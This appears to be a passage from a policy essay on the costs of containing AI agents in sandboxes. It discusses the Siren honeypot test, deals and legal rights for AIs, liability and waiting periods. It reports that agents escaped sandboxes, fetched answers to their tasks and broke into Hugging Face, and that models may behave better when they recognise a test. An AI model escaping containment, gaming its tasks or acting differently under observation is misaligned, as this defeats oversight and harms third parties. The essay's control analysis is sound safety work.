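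Developers could try to limit this skill by leaving attack reports out of the training data. A security commentator quoted in Risky Bulletin says that nobody should be surprised when models trained on large numbers of these reports use their tactics. If so, a model trained without them should be less inclined to attack, and perhaps less able to. But finding a security flaw takes much the same understanding as finding an ordinary bug, so removing the reports may have little effect on a model that is excellent at programming.

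Developers can also train a model not to use a skill it has. CoSAI describes a test of nine leading models in which the newer ones tried standard attacks more thoroughly but missed an escape route that others had found. CoSAI thinks safety training may have suppressed that ability. One missed flaw is weak evidence, and CoSAI warns that further training can remove such restraints entirely. Models whose weights anyone can download may never have had such restraints. CoSAI reports that one of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, escaped a test sandbox in August 2026 to fetch the answers to its tasks.

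The more dependable option is to use weaker models where they are good enough. The defender still needs a skilled model to test its sandboxes, since a weak tester would raise κ. It could keep that model offline, with practice targets and no customer data, and give everyday work to a less skilled one. The defender would lose little by using the weaker model to summarise documents, but a great deal by using it for difficult programming, where the skilled model is worth its price.

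### Agents that don't try to leave

The most direct way to lower v is to train agents to respect their limits. The best evidence so far comes from Siren, a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something outside that would help them finish. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that the test has 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a stronger outer sandbox. No task includes instructions or permission to leave the weakened sandbox.

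Siren distinguishes between reaching outside and misusing what is there without a reasonable claim to permission. Mythos 5 committed such misuse in 25.8% of cases and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did so in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, but they still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32%.

Plain instructions also helped. Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the researchers described the sandbox and its rules and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. The researchers also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses and used an automatic check on each action before it ran. With all three measures in place, five models had no cases of misuse and Mythos 5 had a misuse rate of 0.1%. Writing instructions takes almost no effort, so all defenders should probably do it, whatever other defenses they use.

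Misuse fell by a factor of 16 from Mythos 5 to the worst of the newer models. If the agent's gain from an escape fell by the same factor, deterrence in the running example would cost about $1 million instead of $15.6 million. That is a large assumption, and Anthropic hasn't fully established why the newer models did better. It also warns that the results aren't real-world rates and that these measures don't replace repairing the sandbox.

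Kapoor and Narayanan think that extra money is more likely to be effective if spent on control than on alignment, which means training AI systems to have the intended goals. Siren is some evidence against this view, because a change in behaviour between model versions did more than most defenders could achieve by fixing flaws. Their case is stronger for harms that a company can't tolerate even once, because a fixed flaw stays fixed however the agent behaves.

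The cost of deterrence is proportional to vr/(cμ), so the savings from different measures multiply. Halving v and r and doubling c and μ would cut the cost to a sixteenth, which means the defender doesn't need a large improvement in any one variable. In practice the savings will overlap somewhat. For example, an agent trained to give up sooner also gains less from a long run.

### Giving agents a reason to cooperate

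A defender could instead make staying inside more attractive. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes blocking an AI's harmful options from shaping its incentives in other ways, such as making good behaviour turn out better by the AI's own standards. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems basic legal rights to own property and make contracts. An AI that could trade and rely on the courts would have something to lose by turning against people. Others propose deals that promise an AI a reward if it reports a problem or admits to conflicting goals.

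In the race model, a deal saves money when removing the relevant flaw costs the defender more than finding it costs the agent. This assumes that the agent loses the reward if it escapes and values it at face value. Each dollar paid then lowers the gain from escape by a dollar and the cost of deterrence by κ ÷ (c/r), the defender's cost of removing the flaw divided by the agent's cost of finding it. In the running case, that saving is $2,600 ÷ $500, or $5.20. It would be only 52 cents if finding the flaw cost the agent $5,000. As agents become more skilled, deals will be worth offering for more defenders.

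The argument holds only if the agent wants something the defender can provide, believes the defender will provide it, and expects to lose it by escaping. A company that can retrain or delete the agent at any time can't easily make a believable promise, which is why Salib and Goldstein look to the law. It is also unclear what the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have wanted, since most already had the answer they needed. Rewarding an agent for admitting bad intentions could also encourage it to invent them.

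Blocking options only works against routes that people have imagined. Carlsmith considers the central challenge to be "superhuman strategies", meaning ways of gaining power that people couldn't have thought of. An agent with a good reason to stay has less reason to look for such a strategy, so incentives are more valuable for very capable agents, but a failed deal with one is also more dangerous.

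### How far a defender can check an agent's motives

A clean test result doesn't rule out rare misconduct. If an agent does nothing wrong in 1,700 independent trials, its rate of misconduct could still be as high as 0.18%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million sessions a year would produce about 1,800 cases. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. The trials also have to resemble real work, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

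Defenders can also examine what agents have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company missed a break-in when it first searched its records. Anthropic wanted to disclose its findings quickly and relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts. Those agents overlooked a set in which the model had internet access, and Anthropic noticed these transcripts only in August, while collecting others for METR. The wider search that followed had a different weakness, because it used Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models. If Claude and the agent under review shared a blind spot or a motive, the search could miss misconduct.

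Evidence about motives also has to be gathered again for each new model. Permissions are much easier to verify, because a defender can inspect them directly and they apply to any model. A careful defender would therefore give an agent only as much authority as its record supports, and would not grant access that could cause a catastrophe just because the agent did well on tests. In the running example, even a 0.18% yearly chance of a $300 million loss would cost an average of $540,000 a year, which the company could easily afford, but it might not survive the loss itself.

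### Making developers pay for harm to others

Everything so far assumes that the defender wants to prevent the whole loss. But Just Security stresses that the victims of the July break-in were innocent third parties. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. In the race model, liability would raise the developer's loss, L, to include the harm that now falls on others.

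A company that is liable for only part of the loss from a compromise can leave others with a large expected loss to save itself a little money. Suppose deterrence costs $17 million and the agent is valuable enough to run at that price. A company that bears only a tenth of the $300 million loss would spend about $13 million and accept a 13% chance of compromise. After counting its share of the expected loss, it saves about $270,000 compared with full deterrence, but other people face an expected loss of $34 million. If the company had to pay for the whole loss, it would buy the extra defence.

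Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm its agent caused only if it failed to take reasonable care, and Just Security notes that OpenAI had taken steps to contain its models. Under strict liability, the developer would pay however careful it had been. Strict liability fits the model better because it gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that a court wouldn't know about. But it could also discourage useful research, and some of the affected companies couldn't have sued because they never noticed the break-ins.

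Liability also stops being an adequate deterrent when the damage exceeds what the company owns. A firm with $30 million can't pay $300 million, so it has no financial reason to prevent the damage beyond what it can pay. Compulsory insurance could close that gap. If the yearly chance of a $300 million loss were 1%, an insurer would have to charge at least $3 million a year. If the company cut that chance to 0.2%, the fair premium would fall to $600,000, saving the company $2.4 million a year.

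But the insurer has to be able to tell a good sandbox from a bad one. If it charges every company the same premium, insurance lowers the company's own L and weakens its reason to invest in containment. With so few escapes on record, insurers would have to rely on inspections and escape tests for years before they had enough claims data to use.

### Sharing the cost of repairs

Many AI companies build their sandboxes from the same open-source parts, so one repair can protect all of them. If ten companies shared the $15.6 million cost equally, each would pay about $1.6 million, and the agent would be affordable again. OpenAI and Trail of Bits already help maintainers strengthen important open-source software through a programme called Patch the Planet. Trail of Bits carried out its escape exercise as part of that work.

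Each company would still prefer the others to pay, because it can use the repaired software either way. A law or an industry agreement could require each company to contribute in proportion to its computing power. The money should go mainly to preparing and reviewing repairs, since maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. A shared fund can't help with the parts each company builds for itself, and some of the worst failures in 2026 involved such parts.

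### Waiting before using a stronger model

By mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on AI companies to "pace the frontier" because he was concerned that safety work was falling behind. In a more detailed plan in November, he proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The wait would be part of a wider law for leading AI companies, with outside testing and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

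Delaying a new model's broad access inside the company gives defenders time to use it against their own systems first. With 14 days to write a patch and 43 to install it, an organisation could complete one round of repairs in 60 days. If it installed patches in three days, it could complete three rounds in that time and five in 90 days, and defenders could use each round to look for flaws they missed in the last. Large backlogs would remain. At about 100 repairs a month, open-source maintainers would fix 200 to 300 of the roughly 4,460 flaws on Anthropic's list that have no known patch in 60 to 90 days.

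The wait also slows the growth of r. If the cost of an exploit falls tenfold a year, the defence needed for deterrence grows about 1.5-fold in 60 days and 1.8-fold in 90. Waiting that long between generations gives repairs time to catch up, as long as companies use the time for repairs and competitors have to wait too. Keeping an agent worth $10 million a year idle for 60 to 90 days would cost $1.6 million to $2.5 million. A leading AI company would lose far more, because the wait would also delay its research.

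Kapoor and Narayanan would rather slow companies down through standards for how they are run, so that known precautions reach the teams that need them. Such standards might have done more than a waiting period in July 2026, when OpenAI already had warnings it failed to act on. To prevent a similar escape, a waiting period would also have to cover testing, because the agents that reached Hugging Face were taking a test rather than helping to build anything.
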